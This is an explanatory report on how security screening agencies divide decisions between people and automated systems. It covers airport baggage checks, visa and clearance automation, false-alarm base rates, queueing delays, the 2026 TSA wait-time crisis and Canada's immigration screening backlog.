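# Human and Automated Decisions in Security Screening: Cost, Time and Delay

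## What is security screening, and how is the work divided between people and machines?

Security screening is the checking of people, bags, goods or applications for threats before an authority lets them through. Airports screen luggage, immigration departments screen people who want to enter a country, and governments screen staff before trusting them with secrets. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, defines screening more narrowly. Its definition, as quoted by the pilots' federation IFALPA, is the use of "technical or other means" to find weapons, explosives and other dangerous items. IFALPA objects that this wording excludes risk-based schemes for people other than passengers, such as the Known Crew Member programme in the United States. Both searching bags and vetting people require decisions about which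 tasks to leave to machines.

### A bag, a visitor and a job candidate

At an airport checkpoint, a passenger puts a cabin bag on a belt, an X-ray machine makes an image, and an officer searches the image for guns, knives and bombs. Software can now search it too. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a 2019 study, describes systems that mark possible explosive material in the image to help the officer decide. If something looks wrong, staff open the bag or swab it for traces of explosive.

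When a visitor applies for a visitor record to stay longer in Canada, screening means inspecting a file. The immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes the procedure in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. A software tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases, which an officer would very probably have approved anyway, and officers judge eligibility in the rest. In every case, an officer does all the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision.

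Candidates for a US security clearance go through a longer process. They fill in a questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police records. Investigators check employers, schools, police files and credit reports, and an adjudicator weighs the results. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), adjudicators apply standard guidelines to each person's circumstances and assess "loyalty, trustworthiness, and reliability".

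All three procedures follow the same steps. The agency collects information, such as an image or a form, and compares it with known signs of threat, such as the density of an explosive, a name on a watchlist or an unpaid debt. If something matches, an officer or a machine raises a flag. Staff then resolve the flag by finding out whether it indicates a real threat or a false match, such as a block of cheese with a density similar to an explosive's or a stranger with the same name as someone on the watchlist. The last step is the decision to let the case through or stop it. Machines can do some of these steps and people the rest, so "automated screening" can describe very different arrangements.

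### Who decides what

In the simplest arrangement, people examine everything. They may use equipment, such as an X-ray machine, to produce images, but they interpret the images themselves. Some clearance work follows this pattern. DCSA's *e-Adjudication* describes an automated service for Tier 1 investigations, which cover basic suitability and credentials, and Tier 3 investigations, which are for Secret clearances. It does not list Tier 5, the level for Top Secret.

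A machine can also flag possible threats while a person makes the decision, an arrangement common at airports. The officer at the checkpoint sees every image, whether or not the software has marked a suspicious shape, and can clear something it flagged or stop something it didn't. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) lists body scanners, trace detectors and X-ray systems among the current equipment, and notes that many such machines "rely on the screener for the final security decision".

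Some newer screening technologies need no screener. ICAO gives explosive detection systems and software that recognises prohibited items as examples. An explosive detection system can clear hold baggage, the bags that travel beneath the cabin, before any officer has seen an image of it. In alarm-only viewing, officers see an image only when the machine has raised an alarm. The decision on every other bag is automated, meaning that it takes effect without a person examining the case.

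Governments make automated decisions about people as well as baggage. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) created a travel authorisation, ETIAS, for visitors who don't need a visa. Under Article 21, the central system must issue the authorisation automatically if its comparisons find no match. If they find a possible match, a check follows to see whether the data correspond to the applicant's. If the match is confirmed, or doubt about the applicant's identity remains, the application goes to a national unit, which assesses the risk and decides whether to issue or refuse the authorisation.

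Australia had been granting visas automatically for years. The Department of Home Affairs' *FOI Request*, a 2021 freedom-of-information reply, reports 4,178,343 automatic grants in the financial year 2018–19, or 58% of the 7,183,111 finished applications for the visa types it lists. Computers granted 99% of Electronic Travel Authorities, a simple permit for short visits, but only 10% of ordinary visitor visas and 8% of student visas. They refused nobody, because the department's systems "cannot, by design, issue refused decisions".

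Other agencies do allow automated refusals. Visitors from visa-waiver countries need an online permit, the Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA), before a short trip to the United States. An internal memo from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), *Electronic System for Travel Authorization* (2009), told officers that ESTA applicants "can be automatically denied". The grounds are blacked out in the public copy. In December 2025, CBP's Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) proposed changes to the system and allowed 60 days for comment. The campaign site Papers, Please! objected in *CBP keeps its app for US visitors secret* (2026) that the plan would let a phone app "auto-deny" some applications under unpublished rules, using code that nobody outside the agency could inspect. Van der Velde's *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*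 (2026) found that another part of the plan, compulsory disclosure of social media accounts, was still a proposal on 3 December 2026.

An agency's rules can establish who signs a decision without settling how much that person relied on software. IRCC says in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal, and that it trains officers not to treat a missing automatic approval as a reason to refuse. But its software also triages cases, so some get less examination than others. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study's argument that this sorting shapes outcomes well before an officer signs a refusal. The Koala News, an education outlet, raised a similar doubt about Australian student visas, suggesting that a human refusal might be a reasoned judgement on the merits or a decision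 to trust a computer's recommendation.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Four measures describe how well a screening system works. The detection rate is the share of real threats that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and it is the figure that matters most to an officer looking at an alarm.

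Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through a screening system and 10 of them are threats. The system detects 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the other travellers.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless travellers | about 50,000 | about 950,000 | 999,990 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9 divided by roughly 50,009, or 0.018%. An alarm raises the chance that a given traveller is a threat eighteenfold, from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,600. Cutting the false alarm rate fiftyfold, to 0.1%, would leave about 1,000 false alarms for the same 9 correct ones, so more than 99% of alarms would still be wrong. Most alarms are wrong because threats are so rare, and resolving alarms more carefully does not change that.

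Real base rates can be this low. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened more than 904 million people in 2024 and found 7.4 firearms per million people (TSA, 2025). This figure counts only the guns found, so the rate of guns carried is at least as high. It does not measure how many people intended an attack.

In *eAdjudication*, Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020) tested the software that grants US clearances automatically when a file is clean. The program compares each answer and record check with a list of permissible values. A single value off the list, such as a misremembered graduation month, sends the case to a person. They ran the program on 6,331 Secret-level cases that human adjudicators had already finished. It passed 224 and flagged 6,107, but the adjudicators had decided in the candidate's favour in all but one of the flagged cases. The positive predictive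 value was therefore 0.016%, close to that in the invented example, but here the high false alarm rate of 96.5% also contributed.

When the team loosened the rules, the number of automatic passes rose to 787, and the one unfavourable case still went to a person. This is weak evidence of safety, because a sample with only one unfavourable outcome gives a very good measure of false alarms but almost no information about the detection rate.

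### Wrong clearances and wrong refusals

These numbers help explain why several agencies have automated approval but not refusal. Because most people are harmless, most automatic clearances are correct, but most automatic refusals would be wrong. In the example of the million travellers, a machine that cleared everyone without an alarm would let one threat through among some 950,000 people. If it also refused everyone with an alarm, it would turn away about 50,000 harmless travellers to stop nine threats.

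Counting errors does not settle the matter, because wrong clearances and wrong refusals differ in the harm they do and in how easily they are noticed. A wrongly cleared bag can bring down an aircraft. If the attack fails or never comes, the agency may not learn that its machine missed something, because no officer has looked at the bag and nobody complains. A wrong refusal affects one harmless person, who loses a trip or a job. That person usually knows about the refusal and has good reason to protest, if there is someone to protest to. The 2009 ESTA memo tells border officers how travellers who were denied because of "unintentional error(s)" on the form might still gain admission, but this is little help to a person whom the denial has kept from boarding.

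Passing an automated check also establishes more than failing one. New Zealand plans to automate visa approvals and leave rejections to staff. In RNZ's *INZ introducing automated decision-making in $336m overhaul* (2025), Immigration New Zealand manager Karen Bishop explained that automated checks confirm that an application meets all the criteria, but when one fails, a person needs to find out whether the applicant really falls short or has merely left something out. However, Immigration New Zealand's *Automated electronic decision making* (2022) allowed a system to refuse an interim visa.

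### Two kinds of overreliance

Overreliance on automation means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy justifies. Overreliance on human judgement means keeping people on tasks where they are slower or less accurate than an available machine, or than people and a machine working together. The amount of automation does not show whether either is happening. Australia's four million automatic grants would be overreliance on automation only if the checks behind them were too weak for the risk.

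Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people affected by it discount information that contradicts the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates errors of omission from errors of commission. An officer makes an error of omission by overlooking a knife because the machine drew no box around it, and an error of commission by rejecting a harmless bag because the machine did draw one. ICAO's model training course warns screeners about "overreliance on the bounding box" for this reason.

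Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. An officer who has resolved thousands of false alarms and then dismisses a correct alarm may be showing this aversion. Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, but an officer can have neither, so the two are not simply opposite ends of one scale.

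In *Humans and Automation*, an early and widely used classification, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They attributed much disuse to false alarms, which are often frequent because whoever set the system's threshold ignored the base rate. Designers and managers make a different mistake, which Parasuraman and Riley called "abuse", when they automate work without regard for how it affects human performance. They argued that abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

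An officer's error in using a machine's advice is different from an agency's decision about how to divide the work. If a bomb gets through in a suitcase because an officer looked at the image and trusted the absence of an alarm, the officer made an error, and better training might prevent the next one. If the agency had arranged for the machine to clear bags without an officer seeing the image, nobody on duty misjudged anything, so training would not help, and any fault lies in that arrangement. The same distinction applies to work done by people. An officer who ignores good advice has misjudged a case, whereas an agency that has adjudicators read thousands of clean files by hand has chosen how to organise the work, whatever those adjudicators think of software.

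One concern about these choices is that agencies short of money and time will hand decisions to machines that are not accurate enough, and that threats will get through or harmless people will suffer. Another is that agencies will keep people on work that machines could do as well or better, and that travellers, applicants and employers will wait months or years for answers that were never in much doubt.

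## Why do cost and time pressure push agencies toward automated decisions?

The cost-and-time argument for automated decisions has four premises. Staff costs grow with the number of cases. Everyone can see a queue, while missed threats are rare and often go unnoticed. Once an agency has bought a machine, each extra case adds little cost. The managers who divide the work between people and machines answer for their budgets and waiting times. If all four hold, we should expect agencies to automate even where nobody has shown that the machine is more accurate.

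### The four premises

In 2025, more than 906 million passengers went through TSA screening with about 2.1 billion carry-on bags and 480 million checked bags, according to *TSA Modernization* (Sununu, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of the big US airlines. If an officer spent ten seconds on the image of each carry-on bag, that task alone would take 5.8 million hours a year, the full-time work of about 2,900 people. The real number must be higher, because a lane needs someone at the screen even when no bags are coming. Staff costs therefore rise in steps, one lane at a time. *Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Preparation* (Kierzkowski, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $120 million a year for screening staff at the Paris airports. New officers also take four to six months to train for checkpoint work, Ha Nguyen McNeill, then the TSA's acting head, told Congress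 (GBH, 2026).

Airlines and travellers notice delays at once. The National Research Council's *Airline Passenger Security Screening* (1996) counts delay among the biggest costs of aviation security, because business travellers lose working time and airlines pay to rebook passengers who miss connections. Missed threats are much harder to count. According to INFORMS's *Making Skies Safer* (2008), a survey of research on passenger screening, attacks are so rare that it is hard to judge whether a system for picking out risky passengers has worked. The TSA runs covert tests of its officers, but travellers don't see the results.

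This second premise fails after an attack, and pressure to shorten queues is strongest in years without one. Within two months of 11 September 2001, Congress ordered certified explosives screening of every checked bag by the end of 2002, and the government spent several billion dollars before anyone had analysed baggage screening systematically. According to *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program*, an essay on private screening, policy shifted after 2001 from avoiding travel delays to avoiding catastrophic misses, and a 2012 law turned attention back to delay.

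The third premise concerns the price of machines. A computed tomography (CT) scanner, which makes a three-dimensional image of a bag, costs as much as $800,000, compared with $65,000 for a two-dimensional X-ray machine, according to *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security* (Jacobson, 2026). If an $800,000 scanner lasts ten years and handles 1,000 bags a day, its purchase price comes to 22 cents a bag. At 2,000 bags a day, that falls to 11 cents, while the wages of an officer who looks at every image stay about the same per bag. The National Research Council made the saving conditional, however, saying that more expensive equipment may pay for itself if it needs fewer checkpoints, or fewer people to run it and resolve its alarms.

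An agency short of money may not be able to afford the upfront cost of new screening machines. At current funding, the TSA expects to finish installing CT scanners in fiscal year 2049, Sununu said, though with enough money it could finish by 2029. A shortage of money therefore favours the cheapest kind of automation, which is a new rule for existing machines. At the same hearing, Chris McLaughlin, chief executive of Dallas Fort Worth airport, urged the TSA to consider alarm-only viewing on its existing X-ray machines in "appropriate low-risk environments", partly to make up for the missing CT scanners. Under that plan, officers would view only the images for which the machine raised an alarm.

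Managers are accountable for their budgets. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut 8,400 screening posts, about 14% of the total, according to Everett Kelley, president of the officers' union AFGE. Private contractors would replace about 4,500. Kelley told the hearing that the remaining cuts, about 3,900 posts, would have to come from "improved efficiency". A director who must run the same checkpoints with that many fewer people has a strong reason to buy software. But the director would also be held responsible for a bomb on an aircraft, so the pressure to automate is strongest where any loss of security is hard to see.

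### Who wants automation, and what they gain

Airports want automation because crowded checkpoints limit how many passengers they can handle. Dallas Fort Worth is paying for its own new checkpoints, part of a building programme of about $12 billion that will raise its lanes from about 44 in 2019 to more than 80. Airlines bear much of the cost of delay and want others to pay for reducing it. Sununu asked Congress to support algorithms that speed up screening and to stop using passengers' security fees to pay down government debt. That diversion amounts to $1.68 billion in fiscal year 2027.

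Automation gives the TSA shorter lines and a smaller payroll, and it gives suppliers sales. 95.5 WSB's *TSA testing new technology at Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta International Airport* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, David Cummins, wants to bring checkpoint technology "out of the dial-up age". SeeTrue, which makes software that finds prohibited items in CT images, promised faster checkpoints "without adding staffing burden" in a press release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency. Because SeeTrue profits from selling the software, its customers need independent measurements to judge that promise.

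Auditors are better placed to judge because they neither sell scanners nor run checkpoints. Kelley asked Congress to halt the spread of private screening until the Government Accountability Office, its audit office, had compared private and federal screening over ten years for cost, security and staff stability. The union has its own interest, because its members would lose jobs if private screening spread.

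### How a queue responds

Queues respond to small changes in workload more violently than most people expect. In the simplest model, one officer takes cases in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the time each case takes vary at random. The average time in the system, waiting and service together, is then

average time = 1/(service rate − arrival rate).

For an officer who can serve 10 cases an hour, the results are as follows.

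| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Average number of cases present |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 120 minutes | 19 |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 an hour adds 19% to the work but quadruples the average time people spend waiting and being screened. The officer cannot use idle minutes to get ahead on later arrivals, and a busier desk has fewer quiet spells for catching up. Above 10 arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

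If a machine immediately clears half of the 9.5 hourly arrivals, the officer receives 4.75 cases an hour, and the average time for those cases falls from 120 minutes to about 11. This reduction is the biggest advantage of automated clearance and explains much of its appeal. But a machine that clears the easy cases leaves the officer with the hard ones. If the officer can handle only 6 of those an hour, their average time rises to 48 minutes. Everyone still spends much less time than before, but most of the time saved goes to the people the machine clears.

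Extra staff can also cut the wait. Raising the officer's rate by 5%, from 10 to 10.5, would halve the original two hours. Matching the machine's 11 minutes would require a rate of 14.75, an increase of almost 50%. A few more hours of overtime may therefore be enough for a slightly overloaded desk, but a manager who wants to nearly eliminate the queue has a stronger reason to consider machines.

A real checkpoint has several lanes and a morning peak, and its queue clears at night when the flights stop. A visa office has no similar break in demand, so applications it can't process in one month carry over into the next, which is how backlogs like Canada's build up.

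Alarms use up a security lane's capacity. Kierzkowski and colleagues watched a fully loaded airport lane with a walk-through metal detector for 60 hours. On average, 15% of passengers set off the detector because they had not prepared properly (they had left metal in a pocket, for instance). The lane handled about 124 people an hour, and tended to handle fewer in hours with more alarms. In the team's simulation of the lane, it handled 152 people an hour when every passenger was perfectly prepared and 92 when every passenger needed a manual search. A machine meant to speed up a lane can therefore slow it by raising many false alarms, and better instructions to passengers can increase the lane's speed without a new machine.

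### The US airport lines of spring 2026

The longest lines in the TSA's history grew out of a dispute in Congress over funding for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is in the same department as the TSA, GBH reported. The department's funding lapsed on 14 February 2026, and more than 47,000 officers went unpaid, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Chief Says Agency In ‘Dire Situation’ As DHS Shutdown Drags On* (2026). They missed their first full paycheck on 13 March, and many could no longer pay for petrol or childcare. During the spring break surge, the share of officers calling out rose to 11% nationwide, from 4% before the shutdown, and passed 40% at several airports, The Republic reported. McNeill testified to Congress that the agency was having to consolidate lanes, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

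McCarthy (2026) reported in *TSA Wait Times Extend to Two Hours in More Airports* that travellers at Houston's George Bush airport faced delays of up to two and a half hours on 20 March. By 25 March, some waits elsewhere had passed four and a half hours. Officials gave most of these figures, which are peaks at the worst airports and weak evidence of how long the average traveller waited.

The queue formula helps explain the scale of the trouble. When absences rise from 4% to 11%, a desk that served 10 cases an hour serves about 9.3. With 9 arrivals an hour, the average time per case rises from one hour to about three hours and 40 minutes. With 40% or 50% of officers absent, no arrangement of the remaining staff could keep up with normal traffic.

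President Trump ordered the department on 27 March to find the money to pay officers, and most received back pay on 30 March. *Are the Long Airport Waits Over?* (Lee, 2026) reports that call-outs then fell by over 43% and lines shortened at many airports. The funding lapse lasted until the end of April, but in the week of 19–26 April average waits at Pittsburgh and Chicago O'Hare were under two and a half minutes, according to FlightQueue (2026), a commercial tracker that collects airports' own data. FlightQueue had only just begun full monitoring, so it has no comparable figures for March, and the holiday rush had also passed. Even so, the timing suggests that pay was the main cause of the improvement.

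Privately staffed airports provide similar evidence. About 20 US airports use private screeners under TSA supervision (Chappell, 2026, *Why do some U.S. airports have private security, but others use TSA?*). A spokesman for San Francisco's airport, which is one of them, told Rose (2026, *As TSA agents miss another paycheck*) that waits had averaged under ten minutes over the previous 30 days. Black Enterprise (2026) reported that VMD, a screening contractor, boasted on social media of lines under three minutes. CNN found no long lines at any of the 20 airports, according to Turtz (2026, *SPP and TSA-operated US airport security wait times*).

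Under the traditional private programme, the TSA supplies the technology and the contractor supplies the people, so these airports did not have better machines. The difference at San Francisco that month was that screeners were being paid. Kelley calls even this a matter of luck, because the contractors draw on the same federal budget and happened to have already received their money or to have access to unspent funds. McLaughlin said that TSA officers at Dallas Fort Worth, a federally staffed airport, also kept passengers moving throughout with minimal disruption.

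The episode therefore supports steadier pay and staffing far more directly than it supports automation. Software that cleared bags by itself would have freed some of the officers at the screens, which helps when staff are short, but people would still have had to search the bags that raised alarms and pat down travellers. Atlanta opened two automated lanes in 2016, which the TSA's chief called 30% more efficient (Kennedy, 2016, *New Airport Security Lanes In Atlanta Are 30 Percent More Efficient*). Ten years later, nearly 40% of Atlanta's officers called out on a single day, and delays reached three hours. Two lanes could not have made much difference at so large an airport, and more lanes would also have needed officers.

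The TSA has still turned to technology and contractors. In September 2026 it was testing equipment to shorten waits in selected lanes at five airports, including Atlanta, 95.5 WSB reported. McNeill had argued that private screening would protect small airports from future shutdowns, according to the *Hearing Report* from AAAE, the airport executives' association. In May the TSA introduced Gold+, under which contractors would manage the machines as well as the staff. A contractor that controlled both could replace staff with machines and, under a fixed-price contract, keep the savings. Tampa, one of the first three airports named, dropped out in August, and the TSA had discontinued the scheme by 22 September, according to *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* (Berg, 2026). The agency plans to replace it with a revised version of the older private screening programme, ExecutiveGov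 reports.

### Checking some passengers less than others

Risk-based screening reduces the work by giving low-risk travellers a lighter check. The best-known example is TSA PreCheck, whose members volunteer background information to use faster lanes. McLaughlin, who helped to introduce it, attributes it to six months of public anger over pat-downs and a growing threat. The TSA began serious work on the programme in May 2011, launched it at four airports on 4 October and expanded it to more than 40 within a few months.

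Jacobson, a computer scientist who contributed to PreCheck's design, thinks the TSA should use it more. He would keep the cheap X-ray machines in PreCheck lanes, reserve CT scanners for the travellers the agency knows least about, and spend the savings on free membership. CT scanners are also slower, so putting them in every lane creates bottlenecks. He wants 70% of travellers to be eligible. Such a system would have eased the load in March 2026, but no plausible reduction in work per passenger would have made up for the absence of half the staff.

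This approach usually involves automation too, at an earlier stage. From 1998 a computer program called CAPPS chose which passengers' checked bags to examine for explosives. The TSA spent $100 million on a successor and dropped it in 2004 over privacy concerns. In 2002 Chakrabarti and Strauss described a way to get around any such program, which they called the "Carnival Booth" strategy. A terrorist group can send its members on harmless flights, see who gets extra checks, and give the bomb to someone who never does, all without knowing how the program works. Barnett, another operations researcher, concluded in 2004 that prescreening might improve security if it meant more checks for selected passengers and no fewer for everyone else. That would leave little of the saving.

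Virta and colleagues (2003), whose work INFORMS summarises, compared using explosive detection machines only on the bags of selected passengers with using them on all checked bags, as Congress had ordered. Each dollar bought significantly less extra security when the machines examined every bag.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 bags in a million contain bombs, that a machine detects 90% of the bombs in the bags it examines, and that each examination costs a dollar. The prescreening program selects 50,000 bags, which contain 6 of the 10 bombs. Examining those bags costs $50,000 and finds 5.4 bombs on average, or about $9,300 per bomb. Examining the other 950,000 bags finds 3.6 more on average, at about $264,000 each, because those bags contain far fewer bombs per bag.

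The result depends on how well the program selects. If it did no better than chance, finding a bomb would cost about $111,000 in either group. McLay and colleagues (2005) likewise concluded that when the selected group is small, the accuracy of the prescreening matters more for stopping attacks than the quality of the machines that examine the selected bags.

Spending $264,000 to stop a bomb that could destroy an airliner would still be good value, unless the same money could stop more attacks elsewhere. Screening every bag may also discourage attackers from trying, a benefit that a count of bombs found does not include. When Jacobson and two colleagues added deterrence to the model in 2005, they concluded that the value of screening all bags depended on how much it reduced the underlying threat. Nobody can observe that reduction directly, so the model cannot determine whether agencies should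 screen every bag.

### Savings on paper

Much of the cost-and-time argument for automation rests on forecasts, and forecasts about screening have a mixed record. Airlines once predicted that matching every checked bag to a passenger on board would be expensive and cause widespread delay. When Barnett and colleagues (2001) tried it at several US airports, it delayed one flight in seven by an average of about seven minutes, or about one minute per flight overall. The airlines had overestimated the cost of the measure, and forecasts of savings from automation should also be tested in trials.

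Measured savings can be small. New electronic gates in eight PreCheck lanes at Charlotte saved about three seconds per traveller, a TSA spokesperson told The Points Guy, a travel site. That could matter if the gate were the slowest step in the lane. Otherwise, travellers join the bag queue three seconds earlier. Some costs also move out of the agency's accounts. The new scanners may force some travellers to check bags they had planned to carry on, according to Viviani (2026), in *TSA alert*.

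Agencies can also save money without automation. The TSA estimates that expanding private screening, which would eliminate more than 4,000 federal jobs, would save $52 million, PBS reports. Kelley says almost all of this would come from paying contractors' staff less. A forecast of a machine's savings must include the full cost of resolving its alarms, which can determine whether the machine saves money.

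Agencies also tend to count the same gain twice, once as a shorter queue and again as a smaller payroll. In the earlier example, an officer receives 9.5 cases an hour, and a machine now clears half of them. If the manager then halves the officer's hours, so that the desk can serve only 5 cases an hour, the average time for the remaining 4.75 rises from two hours to four. A desk with less capacity has a longer wait when it runs just as close to its limit, even if the remaining cases are no harder than the ones the machine clears.

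Rising demand can also cancel out the gain. If arrivals doubled to 19 an hour because the service was faster, the machine would clear half and the officer would again face 9.5 an hour, with a two-hour wait. It is uncertain how often this happens in screening. Dallas Fort Worth surveyed passengers on a pilot scheme that spares some travellers from London a second security check, and 80% said it would influence their choice of airport for future trips. But they may not act on that intention, and those who did would mostly be switching from other airports. The number of people the TSA screened nationally barely rose between 2024 and 2025, from about 904 million to 906 million, though a shutdown also disrupted flights in 2025. Governments can increase demand more abruptly than travellers do. Before September 2001, US airports checked only a small fraction of checked bags for explosives, and little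 more than a year later the law required them to check every one.

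## How much delay comes from having people examine every case?

In Canada's immigration security screening, where analysts do much of the work by hand, applicants wait months or years mostly because their files sit in a queue. A shortage of staff to read them is only one reason for the queue. In October 2025, Aaron McCrorie, a vice-president of the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), told MPs that the agency's screening inventory, meaning all cases received and not yet finished, held about 195,000 people, up from about 50,000 three or four years earlier (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #8 for Citizenship and Immigration in the 45th Parliament*). An average screening took CBSA staff only about an hour and a half in 2018–19.

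### The path of a file

Applications for visas or permanent residence go first to the immigration department, IRCC. Its officers compare each applicant's history with a secret set of risk indicators and refer possible security concerns to CBSA. In 2025 they referred 0.9% of these applications, according to CBSA's *Fact sheets* (2026).

The rule for asylum claims is stricter, and the agencies screen every adult who makes an eligible claim inside Canada. CIMM (2026), the record of a Commons immigration committee hearing, says that officers first question the claimant and collect identity and biometric information, the federal police run criminal record checks, and CBSA and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) run security checks. People therefore examine nearly all adult asylum claimants in depth, but only about one visa applicant in a hundred.

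At CBSA, an analyst first checks that the file is complete, then searches databases and public sources. If the searches raise no concerns, the analyst issues a favourable recommendation. Otherwise a senior analyst does more research, and if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the law bars the person, CBSA issues an unfavourable recommendation with a written brief. CBSA can also find a case "inconclusive", often because it lacks information. If the concern involves terrorism, espionage or subversion, CSIS examines the file at the same time, and CBSA must wait for its advice before finishing.

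These analysts make recommendations, but IRCC makes the final decision on visas and the Immigration and Refugee Board makes it on asylum claims. CBSA's *Evaluation of the Immigration National Security Screening Program* (2023) found that IRCC had let in 46% of the applicants who received an unfavourable recommendation between 2014 and 2019 and whose cases had since been decided. In four out of five of the cases where CBSA tracked the reason, another department had argued that the visit was in the national interest.

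The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) set time standards for security screening, ranging from two business days for urgent cases to 110 calendar days for ordinary permanent-residence files. It aimed to meet them in 80% of cases. The backlog consists of pending cases that have passed their time standard.

### Two surges and a recovery

Two events overwhelmed the analysts during the five years the evaluation covers. Between November 2015 and February 2016, they processed 10,605 files from Canada's programme to resettle Syrian refugees, more than half of the permanent-residence files they handled in those months. Managers moved staff onto these files and paid for an average of 840 hours of overtime a month, but the backlog kept growing. From mid-2017, large numbers of people crossed irregularly from the United States and claimed asylum. Managers moved staff to the asylum files, although the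 permanent-residence backlog was still rising.

By May 2018, 61% of all screenings had missed their time standard. For asylum claims the figure was 87%.

That month CBSA adopted a plan that eventually contained 64 measures. It hired students, expanded overtime and borrowed staff from other parts of the agency. It stopped repeating some checks on people it had already screened, and stopped waiting for one of the asylum forms when a claimant's other checks were clean. It also worked with IRCC to cut unnecessary referrals, such as those of homemakers with no history of travel or employment. One measure removed a step that had delayed the closure of certain files by 25 days.

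By March 2019 the backlog had fallen by 73%, and staff reported that it was gone by April 2020, before the large automation project that CBSA was planning. Software played a small part, because analysts used bulk database queries to sort cases in which an earlier check had found nothing to report. CBSA introduced the measures together, its screening budget almost doubled to C$12.2 million in the same year, and referrals stopped growing, so its figures can't show how much each change contributed.

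The recovery came even though analysts were working more slowly. Average staff time per recommendation rose from 55 minutes in 2014–15 to 95 minutes in 2018–19. The salary cost of a permanent-residence recommendation rose from C$70 in 2015–16 to C$121 in 2017–18, then fell to C$90 the next year. CBSA attributes the slower pace to more thorough recommendations. That may be true, but the agency had no measure of quality to confirm it, and more overtime explains at least part of the higher cost.

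### The inventory since 2023

The recovery did not last. CBSA's recent figures cover visa, permanent-residence and asylum files together.

| Year | Files referred | Screenings completed | Inventory at year end | Unfavourable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 205,984 | 129,896 | 102,268 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 224,134 | 161,737 | 155,017 | 0.7% |
| 2025 (to a cut-off date) | 134,483 | 96,046 | 185,656 | 0.8% |

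These columns do not quite add up. Adding 2024's referrals to the inventory at the end of 2023 and subtracting the completed screenings gives 164,665 files, which is 9,648 more than CBSA reports. The same calculation for 2025 gives 7,798 too many. Some files may leave the inventory without a recommendation, such as when an applicant withdraws, but CBSA doesn't explain the discrepancy. The upward trend is much larger than the discrepancy.

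McCrorie told MPs that productivity had improved significantly but that volume had grown faster. That explanation fits 2024, when completions rose by 25% but still fell far short of referrals. In 2025, however, referrals dropped sharply and completions dropped just as much, so something besides new referrals was holding up the work. The cut-off date accounts for only part of these drops. CBSA's table includes 105,705 asylum claims for 2025, against 114,533 in its separate annual count, so it probably covers most of the year.

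At the 2024 pace, screening the latest inventory would take almost 14 months. Very few of those files will end in an unfavourable result, especially those of asylum claimants. In 2024, analysts issued 152 unfavourable recommendations on about 120,000 asylum screenings, or roughly one in 800.

CSIS also has far more files to check. Immigration and border officials sent it roughly 300,000 a year over the five years before 2023, more than 493,200 in 2023 and more than 538,000 in 2024, according to CKPG Today's *Immigration lawyers say rising number of CSIS security screenings causing delays* (2025). Its total is larger than CBSA's partly because CSIS also screens people applying for citizenship. One citizenship applicant, Ali Abuhannoud, a Jordanian refugee, told Baxter (2025) that he had been waiting since May 2024, although the authorities had already screened him twice.

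Asylum hearings also depend on these results. Western Standard reported that Manon Brassard, who chairs the Immigration and Refugee Board, testified that about 100,000 of its roughly 300,000 pending cases could not proceed without a screening result. That is consistent with McCrorie's estimate that asylum claimants make up about half of CBSA's inventory. Brassard had earlier said that the checks typically take six to eight months. But the wait for a hearing is 44 months, and two-thirds of the board's cases are not waiting for screening, so most asylum claimants would still wait a long time even if the checks were instant.

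Some applicants wait much longer than eight months. In *Bisultanov v. Canada*, the Federal Court ordered IRCC to decide a permanent residence application that security checks had delayed for 65 months, according to ImmigCanada's *Court Orders IRCC Decision in 90 Days Over 65-Month Delay* (2026). Such an order helps the person who sues, but other applicants may wait a little longer because it adds no analysts. In Winnipeg, dozens of Chinese newcomers protested in July 2026 against delays that they said had left them in limbo. One of them, who had come from Hong Kong in 2018 to study, said "We just want transparency," according to Searle's *Chinese newcomers protest over delays in security screening clearance* (2026).

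Late screening results can also prevent IRCC from meeting its targets for admitting immigrants, according to its *SECD* (2026), a briefing for a Senate committee. The following month, officials sent IRCC's deputy minister the *Info Memo to DM on Longstanding Security Screening Applications* (2026).

### Where the time goes

Reading time determines how many files a given staff can finish. At the 2018–19 rate, reading 185,656 files would take about 295,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 160 people. CBSA plans to add 13 national security screening officers in 2026–27. At the same rate, they would complete about 15,000 screenings a year, whereas referrals in 2024 exceeded completions by about 62,000. So a shortage of readers could easily keep the inventory growing, even though each file takes little time to read. The queue formula describes the same sensitivity to small overloads.

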